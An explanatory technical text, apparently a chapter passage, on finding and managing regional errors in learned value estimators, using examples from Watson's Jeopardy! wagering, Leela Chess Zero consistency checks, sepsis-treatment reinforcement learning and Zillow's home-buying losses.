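A short answer is more like a wrong move, chosen because the evaluator misjudges the resulting position, than an over-bet. A token has no stake that the model could set too high. Even the comparison with a wrong move fails at λ = 1, where a critic's errors cancel on average. Watson's evaluation errors did not cancel in this way.

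## How regional errors are found

The critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested had high explained variance even though it misjudged many partial answers. To find errors like these, developers have to compare the critic's estimates with something more reliable, separately for each kind of situation. Which errors they can detect depends on whether they have exact solutions, a simulator, only the model itself, or only a log of past decisions.

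### Exact solutions

In a solved game, a program can find the size and sign of every error by subtracting the true value from the estimate in each position, including positions that normal play never reaches. Grupen and colleagues checked AlphaZero's tic-tac-toe values this way, then sorted the errors by number of training visits, which pointed to their cause.

Complete solutions exist only for small games and the late stages of some larger ones, but many unsolved games include states with obvious values. In *Jeopardy!*, for example, a developer could generate thousands of scores that give a player a lockout before the last clue, and check that the network returns a value close to 1 for each. This check takes almost no effort, but testing the values just short of a lockout, where the game is still open, requires another method.

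### Rollouts from groups of states

If developers have a simulator, they can check the network's value estimates against rollouts. To audit a network like Watson's, they could start by grouping endgame states by the number of clues left, the distance to a lockout, and the number of similar states in the training games. States just above and just below the lockout threshold belong in separate groups. A network that smooths over the threshold gives values that are too low on one side and too high on the other, and these errors could cancel if the states were grouped together.

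The audit then takes the same number of states from each group, because a sample from ordinary games would contain too few rare states. For each state, it subtracts the average rollout result from the network's estimate and keeps the sign. The rollouts must follow the policy whose value the network is meant to estimate. Otherwise, differences in play would be counted as errors.

Keeping the sign of each error also saves computation. Suppose a group contains 400 states with equities near 77%, and the audit plays 25 rollouts from each. The average for a single state has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points, but the average signed error of the whole group has a standard error of only 0.4 points because the noise mostly cancels. The noise doesn't cancel in the average absolute error, so even a perfect network would appear to be off by nearly 7 points.

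With many groups, a few will look biased by chance. Among 60 unbiased groups, about three would have an average more than two standard errors from zero, but usually none would be more than three standard errors away. This is a reason to use three standard errors as the threshold.

Biased estimates for a group don't necessarily lead to bad decisions, because equal errors in all the options cancel out. The last step is therefore to run rollouts from the alternative actions and calculate the equity loss. Noise can inflate this figure too. If the audit compares 100 equally good bets, and each bet's rollout average has an independent standard error of half a point, the highest average will be about 1.25 points too high. A perfect bet would then appear to lose that much, which is five times the average loss that IBM's researchers reported for Watson's final system. The audit can avoid this by choosing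 the best bet with one batch of rollouts and measuring its equity with another, much as Double Q-learning uses two estimators.

No number of rollouts will reveal an error in the simulator itself, which also limited IBM's audit of Watson.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Each rollout ends in a win or a loss, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the equity. With n independent rollouts for each of two bets of similar equity, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). A gap of d equals three standard errors when

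n = 18p(1 − p) / d²

For two bets one point apart near 77% equity, this gives 18 × 0.77 × 0.23 / 0.01², or about 32,000 rollouts per bet. The number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. The two bets in Watson's $6,700 example were 0.2 points apart, so distinguishing them by this standard would take about 800,000 rollouts each.

With 32,000 rollouts, an audit that requires a measured gap of at least three standard errors would miss a true one-point gap half the time, because the measurement varies by chance. Requiring only two standard errors would detect the gap about 84% of the time but would raise more false alarms.

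Rollouts by a language model take much more compute, so researchers use fewer. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each reasoning step. When the true value is 0.5, this gives a standard error of √(0.25/256), or 3.1 points, so even a perfect critic would fall outside their five-point margin for a correct estimate about 11% of the time. The standard error is smaller for values closer to 0 or 1.

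The difference between two steps has a standard error of up to 4.4 points, so the measured order of nearly equal steps is unreliable. This noise made it harder for any method to pick the best of five next steps, but it can't explain why the critic did little better than chance, because averages of a few continuations picked the best step with high accuracy against the same reference.

### Shared random numbers

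Much of the noise in a comparison comes from luck that affects both bets, such as which opponent is first to buzz on the next clue. An audit can remove some of this noise by playing the rollouts in pairs, one for each bet, with the same random numbers in both.

Let c be the proportion of pairs in which one bet wins and the other loses. Only these pairs contribute to the difference, so for a small gap the number of pairs needed is about

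n = 9c / d²

With independent rollouts at 77% equity, c is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, which again gives 32,000 pairs. If shared random numbers reduce c to 5%, about 4,500 pairs are enough.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) gives a more general formula for comparing several attempts by a language model at the same task. If a proportion λ of the variance in results comes from the shared luck, independent rollouts need 1/(1 − λ) times as many repetitions to match the precision of paired ones. Sakib calls λ the luck share, and it is about 0.86 in the example above.

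The pairs must stay matched after the bets lead to different play. If the simulator reads random numbers from a single list, one extra event in one game shifts all the later numbers. Sakib avoids this by attaching each random draw to a specific event. In *Jeopardy!*, this could mean one draw for each player on each clue, so that a player's luck on a given $800 clue is the same whenever it comes up.

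The method helps only if the results of the two actions tend to rise and fall together. *DC-Ada* (2026), which tunes teams of robots by comparing simulated runs, notes that they usually do when the change being tested is small. Two very different bets may share less of their luck. Each new pair of rollouts also needs new random numbers. By Sakib's formula, eight rollouts of the same bet that share the same luck at λ = 0.86 estimate its equity only about as precisely as 1.1 independent rollouts.

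### Two misleading rollout audits

An audit can fail when rollouts share random numbers by accident. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) studied networks that predict a distribution of possible scores for each action in simplified Atari games, and tested whether the predicted differences in risk between actions were real. Prasad's first audit copied the game's random number generator along with the game, so every rollout from a given copy had the same future. As a result, all the predicted risk seemed imaginary. Prasad noticed the mistake only because a game with random events had become predictable.

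The second audit made the opposite mistake by setting its threshold too low for its sample size. It ran 200 rollouts per action and counted a difference in risk above 0.05 as real, but two samples of this size from the same action differed by about 0.07 on average. Two-thirds of the predicted differences passed this test, and all of those that passed were noise.

Prasad then increased the number of rollouts to 2,000 and compared each result with the difference between two halves of the rollouts from a single action. The audit sampled states from seven groups, ranked by the size of the difference the network predicted. Between 40% and 95% of the largest predicted differences were false, depending on the game and type of network.

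Some of the clearest errors were in near-terminal states. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the ball was already lost in a fifth of the states in the top groups. All 2,000 rollouts gave the same result, but the network still predicted that one action was riskier than the other.

To check that the audit could detect real differences, Prasad built a small game with known risks, and the audit confirmed 97% of them. Without this test, the negative results could have meant that the audit was broken. The full set of audits used 9.6 million rollouts and cost less than $9 in computing time, so cost is a weak reason to skip an audit when the simulator is this simple.

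### Consistency checks

Developers can find some errors without reference values. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses rules about how the true values of related inputs must compare. If a model's estimates break such a rule, at least one is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

Leela Chess Zero was tested against four rules. If a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after it. Playing the best move should also leave the value nearly unchanged. Swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move gives an equivalent position. Rotating or reflecting the board does too, if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Leela evaluated each position with a search of 400 positions, using the same scale as AlphaZero, from −1 to 1.

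| Rule | Positions tested | Values differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Engine's recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

Large inconsistencies were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move that allowed a mating attack. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The rotated boards were artificial positions without pawns. Such positions are rare in master games, so the higher inconsistency rates on these boards don't describe normal play.

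A consistency check can't detect an error that is the same in both positions it compares. If a network overrates a whole region by ten points, a forced move within the region leaves its estimate unchanged, and the network passes. These checks are therefore better at finding the edges of a regional error than its interior. Fluri and colleagues also warn that a model may pass and still be wrong.

The rule itself must also be true. In *Jeopardy!*, a possible lock-tie can make a slightly lower score better for a trailing player. A check that a player's chance of winning never falls as their score rises would therefore report some correct values as errors.

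Fixing one inconsistency doesn't necessarily fix others. In a separate test on forecasting questions, Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large contradictions between its answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

For programs like AlphaZero, Grupen and colleagues compare the network's policy and value outputs. They calculate the move probabilities that the values of the next positions imply, then measure how far these are from the policy's probabilities. A large difference shows that at least one output is wrong, but a small difference is only weak evidence that both are right, because both can favour the same bad move.

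### Searching for failures

Random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions with the largest inconsistencies. They tested it on rotated and reflected boards, with Leela searching 1,600 positions. In the first run, the share of positions whose values differed by more than 0.75 rose from 0.01% with random sampling to 0.09%. The share that differed by more than 0.05 fell from 15.0% to 8.9%, probably because the algorithm was looking for large inconsistencies rather than small ones.

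A developer can also train an opponent to beat the program, as researchers did with KataGo. This method needs no consistency rule or exact solution, because a loss to an otherwise weak player is good evidence of a serious mistake. The training requires many games against the program, and the opponent may keep exploiting the first weakness it finds and miss the others.

Such a search does not show how common an error is, so a developer still has to measure how often normal play, or a determined opponent, reaches the region. If the search finds no error, a longer or better search might still find one.

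### Low Bellman error

Developers often check how well a network satisfies the Bellman equation, because this requires only the network and a record of steps from one state to the next. The Bellman error at a state is the network's estimate minus the reward and discounted estimate that follow, averaged over the possible next states. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how it depends on the true errors. If Δ(s) is the estimate at s minus the true value,

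Bellman error at s = Δ(s) − γ · average of Δ(s′)

Errors with the same sign at successive states mostly cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a network whose values are too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If its errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, the average size of its Bellman error is about 1, even though its values are just as inaccurate.

Regional errors are especially hard to see because a large one can produce only a small Bellman error. Suppose a game has no discount, and a network's value estimates are ten percentage points too high throughout a region and correct outside it. If play has a 5% chance of leaving the region at each step, the Bellman error inside is 0.10 − 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

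Missing data can hide the error completely. In an example from Fujimoto and colleagues, two states both have a true value of zero, and the data contain only a step from the first to the second. If the network values the first state at C and the second at C/γ, the Bellman error on the data is zero, however large C is.

The same problem appeared in experiments with five simulated robots. Some networks learned by minimising the Bellman error directly, and others by fitted Q-evaluation, which, like TD learning, adjusts only the current estimate towards its target. The data came from increasingly noisy versions of the policy being evaluated. On the noisiest data for a humanoid robot, direct minimisation gave a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its estimates were off by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation gave a mean squared Bellman error of 484, but its estimates were off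 by only 10%.

The Bellman error is more useful when the data comes from the policy under evaluation and the networks being compared were all trained by the same method. Under those conditions, Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with the true error. A high Bellman error also proves that some estimate is wrong. If it reaches ten points in any state, at least one estimate must be off by five points or more. In games of chance, the error must first be averaged over the possible next states, because a single lucky or unlucky step can produce a large difference even when every estimate is right.

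### Agreement within an ensemble

Another common check is to train several networks and treat states where they disagree as uncertain. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this for models that score the answers of language models. Suppose the error of network j is c + u_j, where c is common to all J networks and u_j is specific to one, and these parts are independent and average zero across states. Then

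variance of the average network's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected squared disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The common error c doesn't appear in the second formula. If five networks have a common error with a standard deviation of eight points, and each network's individual error has a standard deviation of two, their estimates typically differ from their average by about 1.8 points, but the average is typically off by about eight.

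If five networks all estimate a value of 0.60, the true value could be 0.60, or it could be 0.70 with the same error in every network. The networks' outputs are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence can show which is true.

Networks with similar designs and training data are likely to make the same errors. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) identifies underfitting and systematic local errors as cases where models are wrong without disagreeing. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) gives an example from particle physics, where every network in an ensemble strongly overestimated the largest values. Averaging the networks did not reduce this bias.

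Disagreement can still help developers decide what to check first. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate how people would respond. When the models estimated the difference between two conditions, and one invalid and one valid estimate were picked at random, the invalid one showed more disagreement about 87% of the time. Disagreement was less useful for judging the level of a single estimate. When the researchers sent the estimates with the most disagreement to humans, human data contradicted fewer of the remaining estimates, but about half were still unresolved whichever cutoff the researchers used.

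Rollouts can provide the outside evidence, but the noise in a single batch looks like an error shared by all the networks. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two references with independent errors. With two batches of rollouts from each state, an auditor can multiply a network's error measured against the first batch by its error measured against the second. Averaging these products over many states cancels the noise and leaves the true mean squared error.

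### Logged decisions and extreme actions

Developers can compare the network's logged estimates with the logged final results within each group of states. This detects consistent biases in the situations that arose, including biases caused by a faulty simulator. The comparison needs a lot of data because each game supplies only one result. Near 77% equity, a five-point bias reaches three standard errors only after about 640 games in the same group.

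Logs contain little information about actions that nobody took, so they rarely show whether another action would have been better. They may also omit something the decision depended on. For example, the *Jeopardy!* records that Tesauro and colleagues used did not include the contestants' confidence.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, which it calls an audit blind spot. In its example, an agent must go around a wall in a small grid, and its route often passes through states that the logs barely cover. The paper proposes a limited number of extra test runs, chosen to fill the gaps in the logs. This requires permission to run the agent, but far fewer runs than an audit that starts without logs.

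Logs can also show that actions reach their limits unusually often in one region. If a program bets the maximum in 40% of endgames but only 5% of earlier states with similar confidence, it may be overvaluing large bets near the end. This pattern is easy to monitor because detecting it doesn't require knowing the true values.

But a pile-up alone doesn't prove that the value function is wrong, because the largest allowed bet is sometimes the best one, as it would have been in Watson's $6,700 example with an 85% chance of a right answer. A sudden change in bet size near a lockout can also be correct, because the value of another dollar changes there. A cap on downside risk can also produce a pile-up, because many bets stop at the largest amount it allows, even if the network's estimates would have led to different amounts.

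A regional error does not always make bets pile up at the limit. A program with a score of $15,000 that bets $5,000 when it should bet $2,000 is over-betting, but its bet is still far below the limit. Developers who use rollouts to investigate a pile-up should therefore also test some of the moderate bets from the same region.

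## Using a learned evaluator when mistakes are costly

An audit can show that a network is wrong in one region before anyone knows how to retrain it there. In the meantime, its users can use a more reliable method in that region, limit the size of the network's actions, act only on estimated gains larger than the likely error, or refer the decision to a person.

### Handing over to an exact method

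Once seven or fewer pieces remain, chess programs use a tablebase to choose a move that keeps the best possible result. The number of pieces never rises, so the tablebase also covers every later position. A tablebase would have prevented the few endgame mistakes that Leela still made after long searches.

This trigger works because it depends only on the position. If a program handed over only when its network's estimate looked uncertain, it would keep using the network in positions where the estimate looked certain but was wrong. The handover can still come too late. If the network overrates a lost seven-piece endgame, the program may trade pieces to reach it, and the tablebase can't then save the game. Programs reduce this risk by looking up tablebase positions that come up during the search, before they are on the board.

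Libratus, a program that defeated top human poker players in 2017, changed methods partway through each hand. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), it played the first half from a lookup table computed in advance and then calculated a more detailed strategy in real time. These calculations ran to the end of the hand, so they required too much computation to use earlier. The switch followed the same principle of using the more precise method once little enough of the game remained, although the lookup table was not a learned value function.

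Poker is harder to divide this way than chess because players can't see each other's cards. Suppose an opponent bets $100 into a $100 pot on the last round. Calling risks $100 to win $200, so it is profitable if the opponent is bluffing more than a third of the time. How often the opponent bluffs here depends on how they play the same hands elsewhere in the game. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore start from an approximate strategy for the whole game and use it to solve the part that play has reached. Without that strategy, a solver could solve this part exactly but with wrong assumptions about how the opponent plays elsewhere.

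An unexpected bet can also trigger a new calculation. Earlier programs treated an unplanned bet size as if it were a planned one. Brown and Sandholm instead solved the rest of the hand again with the actual bet included, which worked significantly better.

### Limiting the size of actions

If no exact method is available, a limit on the size of actions is easy to add. In some of Watson's endgames, a limit on risk raised the chance of winning by reducing over-bets. But a limit also blocks large actions that are correct.

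The earlier example of a player with $10,000, whose network underestimated the curvature of the values, shows both effects. With a 60% chance of a right answer, the best bet was $6,000, but the network recommended $10,000. A limit of $7,000 would raise the true equity from 51.0% to 51.75%, close to the maximum of 51.8%. With an 80% chance of a right answer, betting the whole $10,000 is correct, and the limit would reduce the equity from 63.0% to 60.15%. If these were the only two situations, the limit would improve the average equity only if the 60% case came up more than 3.8 times as often as the 80% case.

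A limit on each action can also allow too much total risk. Suppose a company buys 1,000 houses and its valuations are typically off by $20,000. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about $630,000. But if every valuation is $20,000 too high, the company overpays by $20 million. So when decisions share a regional error, the limit should apply to their total.

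### Requiring a margin

A margin rule keeps the default action unless the estimated gain from switching exceeds the likely error. In the earlier example with three values, the network undervalued not betting by 6 percentage points, so it estimated that betting would gain 2.6 points when it would actually lose 3.4. If an audit has measured errors of 6 points in this region, an estimated gain of 2.6 points doesn't justify the bet.

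The table compares the greedy choice with a rule that requires an estimated gain of more than 6 points. A right answer is still worth 0.97 and a wrong one 0.60. All gains and losses are in percentage points.

| True value of not betting | Network's estimate | Chance of a right answer | Estimated gain from betting | True gain | Loss from greedy choice | Loss with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
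| 0.90 | 0.84 | 72% | 2.6 | −3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 72% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 90% | 9.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

When the network is right, the rule gives up every true gain of 6 points or less. The network's estimates are the same in the first two rows, so no rule based on them alone can make the right choice in both. If those are the only two possibilities, betting is better on average when the network is right more than 56% of the time. This is a reason to use the margin only in regions where an audit has found large errors.

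The size of the margin should depend on the error in the difference between the options, not the error in each value. If all three values are off by the same amount in the same direction, the errors cancel and no margin is needed. But if the value of not betting is 6 points too low and the other two are 6 points too high, the estimated gain from betting is 12 points too high, and a 6-point margin is too small.

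If the direction of the error is known, correcting the value is usually better than adding a margin. In the first row the two have the same effect, because adding 6 points to the value of not betting raises the required gain by 6 points. But suppose the network undervalues the position after a right answer, so that a player who is 90% sure wrongly declines to bet. Correcting that value would lead the player to bet, while adding a margin would make such refusals more common.

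Margins, fractional Kelly stakes and conservative Q-learning are all ways of acting on a pessimistic estimate. Each favours some cautious or familiar action, but in medicine it is often unclear which action that is, because withholding a drug can do as much harm as giving too much.

### Learning doses from hospital records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Intensive-care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the AI Clinician, a system that learned doses from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital.

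The system divided each patient's record into four-hour periods and sorted these into 750 states. It grouped doses of the two treatments into 25 combinations and estimated from the records how likely each combination was to move a patient from one state to another. It then calculated which doses gave the highest expected result, counting survival as 100 and death as −100. The values were in a table, but they could still have regional errors because all patients in a state shared one value, however much they differed.

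The researchers tested the system on records from 128 other hospitals. They estimated a median value of 84.5 for its recommended doses and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The system recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time.

The sickest patients are a thinly covered region. Doctors treat nearly all of them aggressively, so hospitals have many records of such patients but few that show what happens with little treatment. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies on similar data and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very severe organ failure. Many of these patients die even with aggressive treatment, so an option with almost no data can look better. If 60% of treated patients in one state die, their average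 result is −20, and an unsupported estimate of 0 for no treatment would make it the greedy choice. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.

A program can also make extreme recommendations for the simpler reason that it has too few actions to choose from. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. The difference disappeared when the program could also choose fluids and vasopressors. It had detected that the patients needed more care, but the tube had been the only treatment it could select.

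The AI Clinician's developers tried to avoid unsupported choices by excluding transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the records. Their paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) reports that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they had chosen it less often. Rare treatments can look good by luck. If 20 treatments each have a true survival rate of 70% and the records contain ten patients for each, there is a 44% chance that at least one treatment will show all ten patients surviving.

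### Why old records are a weak test

Rollouts can't show which doses are best, because nobody can return a patient to an earlier state and try another dose. Experimenting on very sick patients just to fill gaps in the data would be unethical, and a simulator built from that data has the same gaps.

Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient histories. Their model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. But these simulations followed the doctors' policy, so they mainly tested the model on treatments common in the records. The result is also an average over all patients, which could hide large errors for rare treatments.

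To evaluate a new policy from old records, researchers often use importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to make the choices the new policy recommends. The weight of one patient's record is

w = product over all decisions of π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)

where each π is the probability that a policy chooses the treatment a that the patient actually received in state s. If the new policy always recommends a single treatment, one different choice by the doctor reduces the weight to zero. Suppose doctors agree with the policy half the time and a patient's record contains 13 decisions. Only one record in 8,192 would then match completely, and the AI Clinician's test set from the Boston hospital had 3,417 patients. The developers softened the policy to follow its recommendation 99% of the time, which kept the weights above zero but left most of the weight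 on patients whose treatment agreed with it.

Estimates from a learned model can also be too high. Gottesman and colleagues used a model that valued its best policy at about 70, but with their discount factor and the average length of stay, a policy under which every patient survived would be worth only about 50. When they changed only the random starting point of the method that sorted patients into 100 states, the new policies agreed with the original on just 26% of treatment choices.

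Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the AI Clinician's evaluation, pointing out that a policy of giving no drugs had scored higher than the doctors in most of the developers' tests. They argued that importance sampling allowed difficult cases to be left out of a policy's score when the policy chose different treatments from the doctors. Their own version of the system recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

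Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy scored well because its evaluation counted only patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much smaller group of patients, and had shown only one patient's treatment. These are good reasons not to attribute that patient's recommendations to the original system. But their explanation of the no-drug score also confirms that the evaluation could favour a policy because of which patients it counted. The developers described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept and said it was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

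### Penalising dangerous doses

Members of the original team later tested whether safety rules could improve the AI Clinician. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four dangerous situations, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, or the maximum dose of vasopressors to one whose pressure was already high. They retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each such choice.

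| Policy | Dangerous choices in 984,269 decisions | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 (2.2%) | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.0%) | 99.5 |
| Retrained with penalties | 18,929 (1.9%) | 90 |

The penalty removed only about 6% of the original system's dangerous choices. A firm ban would have removed them all, but doctors don't agree on exact thresholds, and some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need unusually high blood pressure. The doctors gave little or no treatment in 54% of cases of very low blood pressure. They did this more often for patients who were otherwise less ill, so some of these choices may have been reasonable.

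The estimated values should be treated with caution. If survival still counted as 100 and death as −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived. The lower value after retraining is not clear evidence of worse care, because the new score subtracts the penalties.

### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question with more data. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in *JAMA*, they trained a model to decide when patients already receiving the vasopressor norepinephrine should also start a second one, vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine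 dose than doctors did, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37.

When doctors' decisions matched the model's, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. The result was similar across the outside datasets, but with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the reduction was only 9% and no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when the researchers used two-hour periods or weighted every part of the reward equally.

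Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, identified several possible explanations for the result other than a better rule. The records lacked important information, such as whether patients had received the right antibiotics in time. By the study's calculation, an unrecorded factor would need only a moderate link to both treatment and death, raising each by about 46%, to explain the whole result. Another concern was the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death but added a point whenever the norepinephrine dose fell, so 20 dose reductions could offset a death. If this led to too much vasopressin, the objective would be at fault, and even a perfect value estimator would make the same recommendations.

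Murray and colleagues also noted that the benefit was larger than earlier trials would suggest. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (uncertainty range 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials did not test the model's timing, so they don't refute it. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a more direct test of early treatment. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between an early and a late policy for starting vasopressin. The early policy starts it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches a quarter of what the late policy requires. Because the policies are randomly assigned, the trial can show whether starting early saves lives, but it does not test the model's recommendations for individual patients.

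### Referring cases to doctors

The clearest recent evidence of a regional weakness comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their system estimated the risk of death for 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors and recommended the one with the lowest risk. They tested it on the records of 6,928 patients, using importance sampling to score its recommendations against the doctors' choices. A positive difference would favour the system.

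| Patients | System's value minus doctors' value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Reasonable treatments varied widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Abnormal signs in several organ systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| High overall severity of illness | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

In the second and third groups, the system's advantage was significantly smaller than for other patients, though the study could not establish that the system was worse than the doctors. It did about as well with the most severely ill patients as with the rest, so referring patients to a doctor on severity alone would have missed the two weaker groups. Conflicting signs or a wide range of reasonable treatments would have been better criteria for referral.

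Referring a decision to a person helps only if the person decides better than the system. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 intensive-care doctors up to six complex written cases each, and a panel of five experts rated the possible treatments. Without advice, the doctors chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Following the system's recommendation every time would have been optimal in 31.8% of decisions. Doctors who saw the recommendation but made their own decision chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although the improvement over unaided doctors was not statistically significant.

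When the advice was poor, the doctors often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and these adjusted choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. Some doctors wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the case. But they also chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided doctors would have, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

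Giving doctors less specific advice did not improve their decisions. Those who saw two or three options to consider chose optimally 47.9% of the time, and those who saw only options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time. The experiment used written cases with a median decision time of under two minutes, so the results may differ at a patient's bedside.

A referral can also result in a person rejecting the system's best recommendations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that a system meant to improve on current practice must sometimes disagree with doctors. Without an explanation, doctors may struggle to tell a better treatment from a harmful one.

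### Zillow's offers for houses

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It used an algorithm to estimate house prices and aimed to resell the houses at a profit. In November 2021, it announced that it would close the business. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. According to RISMedia (2021), the company expected to write down the value of its houses by about $550 million over the second half of the year, because it had agreed to pay more than it now expected to sell them for. The Real Deal (2022) put the business's loss at $880 million and the average loss at about $25,000 per house sold, before interest.

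Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* explains that the business needed too much capital and that Zillow had to predict prices six months or more ahead. Predicting prices that far ahead is harder than estimating what a house is worth today.

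Even if offers are right on average, the accepted ones tend to be too high. Suppose half of a company's offers are $20,000 above a house's true value and half are $20,000 below. If sellers accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by an average of $12,000 per house it buys. This resembles maximisation bias, except that the sellers do the selecting. Testing the valuations on all houses would miss the overpayment, because the average error would be zero.

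Reducing every offer by $12,000 would not fully solve the problem, because the high offers would still be $8,000 too high and the low ones would be $32,000 too low. If sellers then accept 60% of the high offers and 5% of the low ones, the company still overpays by about $4,900 per house on average and buys fewer houses. A regional error makes the selection worse. If the algorithm overvalues every house in one city by $20,000, more sellers there accept, and the company buys the most houses where it overestimates their value the most.

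An analyst's figures on 650 of Zillow's houses, reported by the National Association of Realtors, fit this pattern but don't establish it. Most of the houses were worth less than the company had paid, and Phoenix, Charlotte and Las Vegas had the most listed below their purchase price. The algorithm may have overvalued houses in those cities from the start, or their markets may have weakened after the purchases.

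Several other causes probably contributed to the losses. Fortune (2021) reported that the housing market had slowed. Sales of houses below $250,000 were level with the previous year's in May but 23% lower by September. Zillow also lacked workers to renovate its houses, so it may have had to hold them longer as the market changed. RealTrends (2022) quoted employees who blamed managers' "overexuberance". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 houses to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion. Selling so many at once may have lowered the prices it received.

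None of these is function-approximation error. A buyer whose estimator gave the correct expected price on the day of purchase could still lose money if the market then fell unexpectedly. To isolate errors in the algorithm, an auditor would need its estimates from the day of each offer, reliable valuations from the same day, and a record of which offers sellers accepted. Comparing the errors by city would show whether they were regional, and comparing accepted with rejected offers would show how much the sellers' choices had added to the errors.
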